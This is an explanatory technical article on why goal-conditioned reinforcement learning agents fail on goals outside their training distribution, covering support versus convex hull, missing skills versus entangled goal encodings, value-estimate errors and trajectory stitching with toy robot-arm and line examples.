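# How goal-conditioned agents fail on goals outside their training range

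## Goal-conditioned agents and four ways a goal can lie outside their training range

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. A goal-conditioned agent takes a goal as input along with its observations, so one trained network can be used for many goals. For example, a robot arm could move a block to any point the user picks, or a character could walk to any square of a maze. The agent's goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), gives the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. Training can cover only some of the possible goals, and the method is appealing largely because the policy might also work for the rest.

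Goal-conditioned agents often do badly on goals outside their training range. In *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained agents on fixed records of simulated robot tasks. They then tested them on starts and goals like those in the records, and on tasks that moved the start or the goal elsewhere. Plain imitation of the records succeeded 59.5% of the time on the nine familiar tasks and 21.7% of the time on the 17 altered ones. The method they designed for this problem fell from 91.2% to 70.9%. Some of the altered tasks are probably harder for any agent (sliding a puck further, for example), so these drops somewhat overstate the effect of unfamiliarity. The averages also combine tasks that are unfamiliar in several quite different ways, and a remedy for one kind of unfamiliarity may do nothing for another.

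### States, goals and a sparse reward

The formal problem adds goals to a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decision-making. The resulting model has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of goals G, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A known function φ maps each state to the goal it achieves. For a robot arm that pushes a block, s includes the joint angles and the position and speed of everything on the table, while φ(s) is only the block's position.

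The reward is sparse. It is 1 when φ(s) lies within a small tolerance of g and 0 otherwise, so the agent gets no reward for moving the block closer to the goal without reaching it. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of γᵗrₜ over time steps t, so reaching the goal early counts for more than reaching it late.

The value V(s, g) is that expected sum from state s with goal g. If the episode ends on arrival, a goal k steps away has a value of about γᵏ for a perfect agent. With γ = 0.95, the value is 0.60 at ten steps and 0.006 at a hundred. Value therefore falls roughly exponentially with distance, so the values of far goals are close together near zero.

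Earlier work kept a separate value function for each goal. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) proposed a single network V(s, g) for all states and goals, arguing that neighbouring goals resemble each other as much as neighbouring states do. Their design is like filling in a large table with a row for each state, a column for each goal, and most cells empty. One half of the network turns a state into a short list of numbers, the other half does the same for a goal, and the dot product of the two lists gives the value for that cell. After training on a random half of the goals in a small grid world, the network gave useful values for the other half.

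With a sparse reward, an untrained arm has almost nothing to learn from because it rarely pushes the block to the target. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem with hindsight relabeling. When an episode aimed at g fails, the algorithm stores each of its transitions again with g replaced by φ(s′), where s′ is a state from later in the same episode, and recomputes the reward. The failed push to g becomes a successful push to wherever the block went. This is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not how the table and the block respond. The method requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen for another purpose.

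In a toy problem where the agent flips bits one at a time to match a target string, a standard deep Q-network solved strings of up to 13 bits, and the same network with relabeling solved strings of 50. In simulated pushing, agents failed without relabeling and succeeded almost every time with it.

Relabeling also determines which goals the policy practises. *GCHR* (2025) defines the substitute goals available at time t as the set of φ(s′) for states s′ between t and the end of the trajectory, so the same trajectory reached every one of them. Relabeling therefore cannot produce a success at a goal that no trajectory reached. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) states that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with its distance, and that when goals are distant the agent may keep learning only from its failures.

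In offline training the agent does not explore at all. It learns from a fixed record of trajectories that people or other agents made beforehand. The simplest way to use such a record is imitation, which Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, describe as follows: take a recorded state and action, pick a random later state of the same trajectory as the goal, and train the policy to make log π(a | s, g) large. The main alternative is temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of an action from the estimated value of the state that follows:

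Q(s, a, g) ≈ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′, g)

Here Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a first in state s when the goal is g. Each estimate is computed from the estimate at the next step, so information about a goal can spread backwards along one trajectory and into another that crosses it, whereas imitation learning has no such step.

### Three blocks on half a table

A constructed example helps distinguish the cases. A robot arm stands at a table 120 cm wide and 60 cm deep, with one, two or three blocks in front of it. A goal is a target position for each block. In every training episode, all blocks and targets lie on the right half of the table, a 60 cm square, and no block travels more than 30 cm from where it started.

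Two people recorded the data. One pushed blocks around the front of the right half and the other around the back. Their areas overlapped in a strip 10 cm deep across the middle, and neither ever pushed a block out of their own area.

Real experiments come close to this. Andrychowicz and colleagues drew the box's starting position and its target from the same 30 cm square. In Yang and colleagues' Push Left-Right task, all recorded starts and achieved goals lie on the right side of the table, but the tests may put the start or the goal on the left.

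A target on the right half is ordinary for this arm even if no block has ever stopped at that point, as long as the other patterns in the training data hold. Each of the following cases breaks one pattern and keeps the rest.

- **Unseen pairing.** A block starts in the front area, 5 cm short of the shared strip, and its target lies 5 cm beyond the strip in the back area. The push is only 20 cm long. Blocks have often started at the one place and arrived at the other, but no trajectory contains both.
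- **Longer distance.** A block must go 50 cm sideways along the front edge of the right half. Both end points are familiar and lie in the same person's area, but no recorded push was longer than 30 cm.
- **Unvisited region.** A block starts 10 cm to the right of the table's midline, and its target lies 10 cm to the left of it. The length is ordinary. No block has ever been there.
- **More blocks.** Four blocks lie on the right half, each within 30 cm of its target and in the same area as its target.

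*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) borrows two terms from research on language that fit part of this list. Systematicity means recombining known parts, such as stacking familiar blocks in a new configuration. Productivity means going beyond the length of anything in training, which the survey illustrates with the number of blocks an agent can handle. A longer push could also count as productivity if length is measured in steps instead of objects.

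### Support and combination

*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives definitions exact enough to sort these cases. Let x be the policy's input, here a state-goal pair, and let D_train and D_test be the distributions of training and test inputs.

- A test is **in-distribution** if D_test = D_train.
- It is **out-of-support** if there is some set of inputs to which D_test gives positive probability and D_train gives probability zero.
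- It is **out-of-combination** if the input has two parts, x = (x₁, x₂), and each part on its own stays within the support of its training distribution, while the two together need not.

Netanyahu and colleagues treat the out-of-combination case as a special kind of out-of-support case. A single goal is out-of-support when a whole neighbourhood around it has training probability zero. The definition uses a neighbourhood because any exact point on a continuous table has probability zero.

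A goal can be new to an agent without being outside its training range. With 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ target strings, so nearly every string used to test the bit-flipping agent is one it did not see in training. The test is still in-distribution, because training and test strings come from the same uniform distribution.

In a milder kind of shift, the two distributions differ but share their support. If most training pushes are 5 cm long and all test pushes are 25 cm long, the arm has still had some practice with 25 cm pushes. If no set of inputs is more than κ times as likely in testing as in training, the average error of a single prediction can grow by at most a factor of κ. When test inputs fall outside the training support, no finite κ exists and this bound no longer applies. A policy may still do well there, but success in training implies nothing about its performance without a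 further assumption, which is why we draw the line at support.

The target on the left half of the table is out-of-support whatever the start. The push from the front area to the back area is out-of-combination, since start and goal are each familiar. The 50 cm push along the front edge is also out-of-combination, so the formal vocabulary does not separate an unseen pairing from a longer distance. The two differ in how many steps the agent must string together, which is a good reason to keep both on the list. A goal with four blocks is also out-of-support. If the input has a slot for a fourth block, that slot was empty throughout training, and if it has none, the policy cannot receive the goal.

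More data of the same kind does not fill the gaps. Ghugare and colleagues prove this for pairings, using a world with five states and two data-collecting policies. Some pairs of states never appear in the same trajectory, however many trajectories the two policies produce. An agent can reach a goal from a state it was never paired with only by stitching, which means joining pieces of different trajectories. Supervised methods tend to lack this ability, according to both Ghugare and colleagues and *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025).

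Support also depends on the goal encoding, the form in which the goal enters the policy. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave their policy the position of the target relative to the object. Under that encoding, the policy receives the push across the midline as "20 cm to the left", which was common in its training on the right half, and only the absolute position of the gripper is new. If the target were given in absolute coordinates, the same goal would clearly be out of support.

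### Why the convex hull misleads

Much writing on machine learning instead draws the line at the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex set that contains them. In the plane, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines interpolation as prediction inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it. For one block on the right half of a table, the hull of the training targets and their support are practically the same square, so the distinction doesn't matter.

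In a maze, the convex hull of the training goals can be a poor boundary between interpolation and extrapolation, because a straight line between two training goals may run through a wall. Schaul and colleagues trained a value network with goals in three rooms of a four-room grid and tested it with goals in the fourth. If the rooms are equal squares in a two-by-two block, the training goals form an L, and their convex hull covers half of the fourth room, divided along its diagonal. Goals in that half would count as interpolation, although the room contains no training goals. Two adjacent cells on either side of the diagonal would get different labels, even though the agent would take nearly the same path through the doorway to reach them.

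Judged by support, the whole fourth room is outside the range, and the agent did poorly there. Its policy scored 24% (±8) on a scale where random movement scores 0 and optimal movement scores 100. Even this score was helped by the agent's earlier encounters with the room's squares as states, though never as goals, because the network could share features between the two. The arm has no such help with the left half of the table, because no block has ever been there as either a state or a goal.

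High-dimensional inputs cause a different problem. A point lies outside the hull exactly when it extends further than every training point in some direction. With a hundred dimensions instead of two, there are so many independent directions that a new sample almost always does this in at least one of them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is smaller. Because the theorem describes a limit, it gives only orders of magnitude for any particular d. At d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

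The same is true of photographs. Balestriero and colleagues took random subsets of the 512 features that a trained image network computes and measured what share of test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Image classifiers do very well on test images like these, so the researchers conclude that whether an image lies inside the hull doesn't indicate how well a model will generalize.

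This matters for agents that receive their goals as camera images. Balestriero and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to keep new points inside the convex hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing the data. The number grew exponentially with that dimension, even for samples from a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. A picture of one block on a table has only two degrees of freedom, the block's coordinates, but as the block moves, the image traces a curved surface through thousands of pixel dimensions. A goal image with the block in the exact centre of the right half will therefore nearly always lie outside the hull of the training images, even though it is a very ordinary goal for the arm.

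The bit-flipping problem is the extreme case. Bit strings are the corners of a hypercube, and no corner lies in the convex hull of the others, so every new target string requires extrapolation by that standard. The agent with relabeling still handled 50-bit strings.

Support also has two weaknesses. It can't be determined from a finite record alone, so one has to know how the data were generated. It also ignores how far outside the support a target is. A target 1 cm to the left of the midline and a target 50 cm to the left are equally out-of-support, though hardly anyone would expect the arm to do equally badly on both.

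### What stays fixed

The world stays the same in all these cases. Schaul and colleagues distinguish a new goal, which changes only the reward function, from a new task, which may also change the transition probabilities. The left half of the table has the same friction as the right, the arm has the same motors, and the reward is still 1 within the same tolerance of the target. The correct action for a given state and goal is the same in testing as in training, and only the mix of states and goals differs. Yang and colleagues assume this about the expert policy in their analysis, and remark that generalization to new goals would be meaningless without it. Adding a fourth block fits the assumption slightly less well because, although the mechanics are unchanged, there is one more object to knock into and the state has new coordinates.

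Because the dynamics are held fixed, a change in the physics cannot explain a failure. Failing on a goal outside the training range also differs from goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Here the goal is given in the input, and the agent typically just fails to reach it. We cannot tell from a low success rate whether the arm is unable to make the required push or can make it but mishandles the input that specifies it.

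## Missing skills and entangled goal encodings as rival explanations

If the arm fails to push a block to a target left of the midline, one explanation is a missing skill, meaning the agent cannot produce the required behaviour under any goal input. The other is an entangled goal encoding, meaning the agent can produce the behaviour, but its goal encoding is so tied to the training goals that a new goal brings out the wrong behaviour.

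*Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) describes a failure that looks like entanglement. The task was to pick up a mug and put it on a plate. When the plate was outside its training positions, a policy trained by imitation often failed to grasp the mug, even though the mug's position was no different from training.

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, split a policy into parts in a way that makes the distinction easier to state. In slightly altered notation:

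π(a | s, g) = h(I(s, e(g)))

The encoder e turns the goal g into a code e(g), I combines that code with the current state, and h produces the action. Freezing I and h and trying other codes can distinguish the two explanations. If no code gets the agent to the goal, the skill is missing. If some code does but e(g) doesn't, the encoding is at fault. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) makes a similar split between a fixed policy that follows skill codes and a mapping that picks a code from the initial state and the goal.

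The claim that "no code gets the agent there" needs a practical standard, because one can always try again. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on language models, treats a task as out of reach if 128 attempts all fail. The 95% upper bound on the true success rate is then about 3/128, or 2.3%.

An experimenter can test the two explanations by changing the goal encoding and the training data separately. Replacing the encoding without adding data should fix the failure if the encoding is entangled, but not if the agent lacks a skill. If a skill is missing, the agent should learn it by practising the required behaviour at goals it already handles, though this practice should do little to fix an entangled encoding.

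The practice needs to take place at familiar goals, because practice at the new goal could fix either problem. In *Dueling World Models* (2026), an agent used a learned model to plan its way through a four-room grid. Its training episodes ended on contact with the goal, so none of the 200,000 transitions started with the agent standing on the goal. The trained encoder placed that state 10.5 cells from its true position, and the planner never succeeded. When the researchers let the data-collecting policy walk through the goal, success rose to 100%. The new data repaired the encoding without changing the agent's moves.

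### An agent on a line

Yang and colleagues built a small test problem in which a point moves around a plane and the best policy just steps towards the goal. A one-dimensional version makes the arithmetic easy. The agent is at position s on a line, the goal is position g, and the right move is

a = clip(g − s, −1, 1)

In each move, the agent covers the whole remaining distance to the goal, up to a maximum of 1. All training starts and goals lie between 0 and 1, and the agent succeeds if it stops within 0.05 of the goal.

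Put the agent at s = 5 with a goal of g = 5.5. The right move is 0.5, which the agent has made many times, for example from 0.2 to 0.7. A network that receives (s, g) now gets an input far outside its training square. A network that receives only g − s gets 0.5, and its output is necessarily the same as for the trip from 0.2 to 0.7. (The difference is enough here because of a translation symmetry: shifting start and goal together leaves the right move unchanged.)

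Suppose the network that receives (s, g) has learned slightly wrong slopes and outputs 1.02g − 0.98s. The agent stops where this output is zero, which is about 4% beyond the goal. For goals up to 1, the overshoot is at most 0.041, so every training goal counts as a success. For the goal at 5.5, the agent stops at 5.72 and fails.

The network does have the skill, though. If we set its goal input to 5.284, without changing its weights or training it further, it moves from 5 to 5.49 and then settles at 5.50.

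Now suppose the goal is at 0.8, well inside the training range, but a heavy crate is in the way. Moving it takes three times the most force the agent has ever applied. The motor is strong enough, but the policy's output stops at the old maximum. The crate stays put whether the agent receives the goal as a position or as a difference. Practice with heavy crates placed between 0 and 1 would help.

If the policy could output larger numbers, some odd goal input might produce a hard enough push by accident. The agent would still lack the skill, which also requires stopping the crate in the right place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes being able to do something in a simple sense, as when someone rolls a six with a fair die, from having an intentional ability, which requires control.

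In the example on the line, s = 5 is just as unfamiliar as g = 5.5, so the failure could equally come from the state input. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) describes this problem in agents that learn skills without goals. When the policy receives absolute positions, the behaviour for a given skill code becomes entangled with the place where the agent learned it, and the same code works unreliably elsewhere.

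Sakib and colleagues found that in maze navigation the state input mattered much more than the goal input. Replacing learned goal codes with exact shortest-path distances left average success about the same in five tasks (48% against 51%). Adding codes of the same kind to the agent's own state more than doubled average success. Their mazes tested ordinary navigation rather than goals outside the training range, so the results don't show which input fails on those goals. They are still a good reason to vary both inputs before attributing a failure to the goal input.

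### Why networks go wrong outside their training range

Training does not settle what a network does outside its data. In the example on the line, consider the rule

a = g − s + c · max(0, g − 1)

The last term is zero for every training goal, so the rule fits the data perfectly for any c. At s = 5 and g = 5.5, its output is 0.5 + 4.5c. With c = 0 the agent makes the right move, and with c = −0.2 it moves 0.4 in the wrong direction. More data from the training square cannot determine c. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that networks that minimise the same training loss can have arbitrarily large outputs outside the training data.

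Gradient descent is more likely to produce some of these rules than others. Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, w·x + b), a straight line with one kink. A network of them computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces. Along any straight path away from the data, this function eventually becomes linear and stays linear, and in trained networks this tends to happen soon. Ziomek and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the data, the networks' outputs continued the trend they had at the edge. Adding a single layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, made the outputs level off instead.

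Linear extrapolation is correct only where the right rule is itself linear. In the example on the line, the rule is linear apart from the clipping, so a small error in the slopes caused only a small miss. Something like this may explain one of Yang and colleagues' results. They trained a point agent mostly on the upper half of a circle, with raw coordinates as input. Imitating clean expert data still generalised well to goals all the way round that circle and a circle twice as large, but imitating noisy data failed because the network fitted the noise. Linear extrapolation is a much worse guess if the right action depends on walls or obstacles.

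Networks with high-dimensional inputs often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text models on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted towards a constant, namely the best single answer a model could give without seeing the input at all:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

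Here yᵢ are the N training answers and L is the loss. Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the network's internal features. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that overlap less with the directions the weights respond to, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the fixed bias terms dominate. The pattern has exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

If the policy on the line behaved this way after training with squared error, f* would be the average training move. When starts and goals are spread evenly over the same range, that average is zero, so the agent would stand still. A robot that receives its goal as a photograph could drift similarly, so that an unfamiliar photograph would have almost no effect and the robot would do whatever was most typical in that state. Kang and colleagues did not test goal-conditioned policies, so this is an extrapolation from their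 results.

Growing outputs and constant outputs are probably compatible because the inputs differ. Ziomek and colleagues' toy networks received a single number that became very large, whereas an unfamiliar photograph has ordinary pixel values in a new pattern.

### Mirrored pushes, longer sequences and ignored goals

A robot arm has only ever pushed blocks to the left, and a new goal requires a push to the right. The push needs new joint commands, so if no goal input produces them, the skill is missing. But someone could mirror the state and the goal, run the old policy on them, and mirror the resulting action. If the arm is suitably symmetrical, this works without any practice, though it changes the policy's output as well as the goal's encoding.

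Whether we call this a new skill depends on what we count as the agent. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, face the same choice with language models. They identify the model with its core function and treat the machinery that prepares its input and samples its output as background conditions. By that standard, the mirror is a background condition, and the network alone lacks the push.

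**A longer sequence of known moves.** From s = 0.5, a goal of 5.5 takes five moves of length 1. The agent knows moves of that length, but g − s = 5 is outside its training range, so the relative encoding no longer helps. Giving the agent nearer goals along the way tests for the skill, but it also does some of the agent's work, because choosing these waypoints may be the hard part. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, separates such abilities by measuring success with and without the prerequisites supplied. An agent that does well only with waypoints can make the moves but cannot sequence them.

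An agent can also fail at a familiar move when it starts from an unfamiliar state. In *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026), a system combined learned robot skills into new sequences. Three of these required retrieving a peg either with the cover already open and the arm back in its home position, or with the peg lying on the table. All three failed because the demonstrations had never started the retrieval that way. Since a skill includes the range of states from which it works, this is a missing skill even though every move in the sequence was familiar.

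If a policy ignores its goal input, trying other goal inputs is useless, and the definition, taken literally, counts every behaviour except the policy's usual one as missing. That seems wrong for a policy that picks at random between pushing left and pushing right. Over many attempts it will do both, so it has the behaviours, but the goal does not control them. Retraining on the same data with a more informative goal encoding might fix this.

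A policy can appear to ignore its goal when it doesn't. Sakib and colleagues distorted their goal codes until the codes ranked distant goals in reverse order, and success fell by only about five or six points. But they fixed each distorted code before training, so the policy could still learn what the code stood for. Swapping the goal at test time is a better check of whether the policy uses it.

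### Whether "skill" means anything apart from goals

One could object that it makes no sense to credit a failing agent with hidden skills. On the standard philosophical analysis, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, an agent has the ability to do A if and only if it would do A if it tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to machine learning: a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". For a goal-conditioned policy, the nearest thing to trying is receiving the goal as input. On this view, an agent that receives g and fails to reach it lacks the ability to reach g, and the encoding explains nothing further. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) reports that Katzir takes a comparable position on language models, attributing their failures to their competence.

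The objection is right that the agent as a whole cannot reach the goal, but two agents can fail equally often and need different repairs. The agent on the line reaches 5.5 when it receives a slightly different number, while the agent facing the crate fails whatever number it receives. Calling both failures a lack of ability hides a difference that an experimenter can measure. Psychologists separate competence from performance for a similar reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question.

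A stronger version of the objection is that an unrestricted goal code could list every motor command in advance, and then almost no skill would ever be missing from an agent that can follow the code. The distinction therefore needs a limit on what a code may contain. A reasonable limit is that the code depends only on the initial state and the goal, stays fixed for the whole episode, and comes from one simple rule for all goals. The number 5.284 meets this limit because it is the real goal multiplied by 0.98/1.02. "Simple" is vague, so some cases will be borderline, but the limit does rule out an encoder that solves the task for the agent.

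### Errors in learned values

An agent may have the required behaviour and a usable goal encoding but still fail because its learned value estimates are wrong. Methods based on temporal-difference learning choose actions with a high estimated Q(s, a, g). Some of these estimates are for actions that never appear in the data, and the method will favour an action whose value is badly overestimated.

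Yang and colleagues saw this in their point problem. An agent that combined hindsight relabeling with DDPG, an ordinary value-based method, overestimated unfamiliar actions, avoided the actions in its data and followed odd paths. Conservative Q-learning counters this overestimation by lowering the values of unfamiliar actions, but on clean expert data it lowered them too much, and its paths stayed in the upper half of the circle. Since plain imitation did well with the same data and coordinates, neither a missing skill nor the choice of coordinates can explain these failures.

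Value errors are more likely to change the agent's choice when the goal is farther away. With γ = 0.95, a step towards the goal raises the true value by about 0.03 when the goal is ten steps away, but by only 0.0003 when it is a hundred steps away. An error of 0.01 would rarely reverse the agent's choice at ten steps but could easily do so at a hundred.

An entangled goal encoding can also cause value errors, because the value network takes the goal as an input and may extrapolate badly from it. In a maze with known shortest paths, an experimenter can test for value errors by replacing the learned values with exact ones while keeping the data and the policy's own goal encoding unchanged. If the agent then succeeds, the learned values were the problem, though the experimenter may need a further test with familiar goals to tell whether the value network's goal encoding caused the error.

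## Starts and goals seen in training but never together

Learned values are the standard remedy when a start and a goal both appear in training but no training trajectory connects them, though these values can also mislead the agent.

### Two trajectories that cross

One recorded trajectory goes from A through W to B, and another goes from C through W to D. Each leg, such as A to W, takes ten steps. At test time the agent starts at A and must reach D. On the half table, A could be a block position in the front area, W a point in the shared strip, and D a target in the back area. The agent can reach D by following the first trajectory to W and then the second from W to D.

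Value backups find this path as follows, with γ = 0.95:

1. The last step of the second trajectory reaches D and earns the reward. Repeated backups carry this value back along the trajectory until W has a value of about 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 for goal D.
2. The first trajectory contains a step into W. That step earns no reward, but its value for goal D is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, because the backup uses the best action at W. It makes no difference that this trajectory went on to B.
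3. Further backups carry the value back to A, which ends up with 0.95²⁰ = 0.36. All along the way, moving towards W now looks better for goal D than turning back.

The second and third steps require the algorithm to train on states from the first trajectory with D as the goal. Hindsight relabeling alone never does this, because D never comes after A in any trajectory. The usual solution is to draw some goals at random from the whole dataset. Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, point out that many of these goals can't be reached from the states they are paired with, and that training on such pairs makes the policy worse. They trained a classifier to estimate which goals are reachable and drew those more often, which improved performance on one simulated hand task by nearly 50% relative to the baseline.

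Plain imitation trains the policy at A on goals between A and B, and at W on goals on the way to both B and D. The pair (A, D) never enters the loss, so the policy's action there depends on how the network generalises. That action may still be right. If every recorded action at A leads towards W, a policy that takes the usual action will reach W, and it has been trained to go from there to D.

But if a third trajectory leaves A in the opposite direction, the policy has two familiar actions at A, and nothing in its training determines which to take when the goal is D. If D is close to the third trajectory but behind a wall, the network could easily pick the wrong action. The agent would still reach D if given W as a goal first and then D, so it can already make all the necessary moves.

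Researchers also use "stitching" to mean finding a rare shortcut in the data, or learning about policies other than the ones that collected it. Ghugare and colleagues call the kind discussed here combinatorial generalization. It is useful even when all the data come from experts. For example, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) note in *OGBench* that an agent that has only seen single objects picked up and placed can join two such episodes to move two objects.

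Ghugare and colleagues tested two popular supervised methods, Decision Transformer and RvS, on unseen start-goal pairs, and both failed even with abundant data. They had to build new datasets for the test because the standard ones contained supposedly unseen pairs.

### Futures of one policy and futures of the mixture

Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, restate Ghugare and colleagues' formal definition of the problem. Several behaviour policies β₁, β₂, … collected the data. Their mixture is the single policy

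β(a | s) = Σⱼ p(βⱼ | s) βⱼ(a | s)

where p(βⱼ | s) is the probability that policy j was the one acting, given that the agent is in state s. Let M^π(· | s) be the distribution of future states when policy π acts from s, with the state k steps ahead weighted in proportion to γᵏ. If R(s, g) is the trained agent's success rate from s to g, there are two averages to compare:

- **In-distribution tasks:** R_id is the average of R(s, g) when g comes from M^βⱼ(· | s), the future of one behaviour policy that visits s.
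- **Compositional tasks:** R_gen is the average of R(s, g) when g comes from M^β(· | s), the future of the mixture.

The mixture in effect chooses a behaviour policy again at every state. If the data contain equally many trajectories of the two kinds, the mixture starting at A turns towards B half the time and towards D half the time, whereas the first behaviour policy never gets from A to D. This difference is easy to overlook because the mixture visits each state exactly as often as the separate policies do on average, and differs from them only in which later states follow which earlier ones.

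The gap between R_gen and R_id measures how much the agent loses on compositional tasks, but it understates the loss on new pairs because the mixture's future also includes familiar goals. For example, an agent that always gets from A to B and never from A to D would still succeed on about half of the mixture's goals beyond W.

### Training on imagined goals

If imitation fails because it never trains on pairs like (A, D), one could add such pairs to the training data. Ghugare and colleagues did this by grouping nearby states into clusters. When a training goal falls in the same cluster as a state w on another trajectory, their method replaces the goal with a state that comes after w. This made supervised methods up to 2.5 times as successful. But the method needs a good measure of distance between states, and each replacement joins only two trajectories.

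Lawson and colleagues instead train a geometric horizon model, a generative model that takes a state and an action and directly produces a sample from the mixture's future. It learns from the relation

M^β(· | s, a) = (1 − γ) P(· | s, a) + γ E[M^β(· | s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the mixture's action there. This is the value backup again, with a distribution over states in place of a number. At the step into W, the model learns to predict whatever it predicts from W onwards, including D. (In practice, Lawson and colleagues take a′ from the same recorded trajectory, so strictly the two trajectories must share a whole step and not just the point W.) To keep distant predictions accurate, they use real future states for the near part of the future and the model's own predictions beyond that.

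They then train a policy by ordinary imitation on data the backup has shaped, with half of the goals real and half imagined. The recorded action from A towards W now sometimes appears with D as its goal. Lawson and colleagues prove that with an exact model and only imagined goals, this training amounts to weighting each recorded action by its value for the goal under the mixture.

Imagined goals raised average success from 31% to 79% across four simulated mazes with a point-shaped agent, and from 0% to 54% in the largest. A generative model trained without backups averaged only 37%, so extra synthetic goals help little unless they join trajectories. In mazes where a four-legged robot saw only camera images, success rose from 29% to 56%, but HIQL, an older value-based method, reached 69%.

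The robot-arm results are perhaps the most informative. On multi-step tests, imitation succeeded 44% of the time after training on long recordings of play, but only 13% when each training trajectory contained a single pick-and-place or button press. Imagined goals raised the 13% to 52%, so better use of short trajectories more than made up for the loss of long ones.

Another approach changes the network's internal features instead of the goals. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) adds a second training loss that makes the features encode which states tend to follow which. This improved imitation on unseen start-goal pairs, but a gap remained in the largest mazes, and the gains were smaller with images.

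### Stitching without value backups

The example with W assumes that two trajectories pass through exactly the same state. Paths often cross in two dimensions but almost never in three, and a robot's state has many more. Even value backups therefore depend on the network treating nearby states alike. Perhaps a network that does this well could stitch without any backups.

In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small grid where an agent picks up boxes and puts them on targets. They compared temporal-difference methods with Monte Carlo methods, which learn from what followed in an episode, without backups. They also varied the number of boxes and the size of the network that estimates values.

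**Exact stitching** means that training contains a path from the start to some waypoint and another from that waypoint to the goal. Here the agent learned to carry boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent quarter, and was tested on carrying them to the diagonally opposite one. With one box, a deep Q-network with backups did almost perfectly, while the Monte Carlo methods did much worse on the test than in training. The Q-network also got worse with more boxes, and with four it never succeeded.

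Many of these failures occurred because the agent entered states it had never seen in training, and had little to do with joining trajectories. The agent should first carry every box to an adjacent quarter of the grid and then carry them all on to the goal. If it moves one box on too early, the boxes end up in an arrangement it never saw in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call a test open if good solutions are likely to pass through such unseen states, and closed if every solution can stay within familiar states.

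**Generalized stitching** means that no single waypoint connects the start to the goal in the training data. In this closed test, some boxes began each training episode already on their targets, and the agent had to move the rest. At test time it had to move all of them. When agents had trained on moving two of three boxes, nearly all methods, with or without backups, did almost as well on the test as in training. Larger networks narrowed the remaining gap for both kinds of method.

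Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that network size matters more for stitching than the choice between the two kinds of learning. I think this goes beyond their evidence, because they varied network size only in the generalized setting, where most Monte Carlo methods already did well. The clear advantage of backups was in the exact setting, and we don't know whether a larger network would have removed it. The generalized test may also be easier than it looks. The agents collected their own data with fairly random actions, so they probably moved some of the already placed boxes during training.

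### Long mazes and short trajectories

Several of the 85 datasets in OGBench, Park and colleagues' benchmark for offline goal-conditioned learning, test stitching in mazes. According to *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025), no trajectory in these datasets covers more than four maze cells, while a test goal in the giant maze can be 30 cells away. To reach a goal that far away, the agent has to join at least eight trajectory pieces. These tests therefore combine unseen pairs of starts and goals with longer distances, and the giant maze largely tests distance.

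HIQL uses two policies. The first uses learned values to choose a waypoint a fixed number of steps ahead, and the second moves the agent to it. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the first policy with a generative model that proposes waypoints. The model predicts likely waypoints with and without the goal as input, and the method amplifies the difference between the two predictions to favour waypoints that suit the goal. Learned values still guide the second policy.

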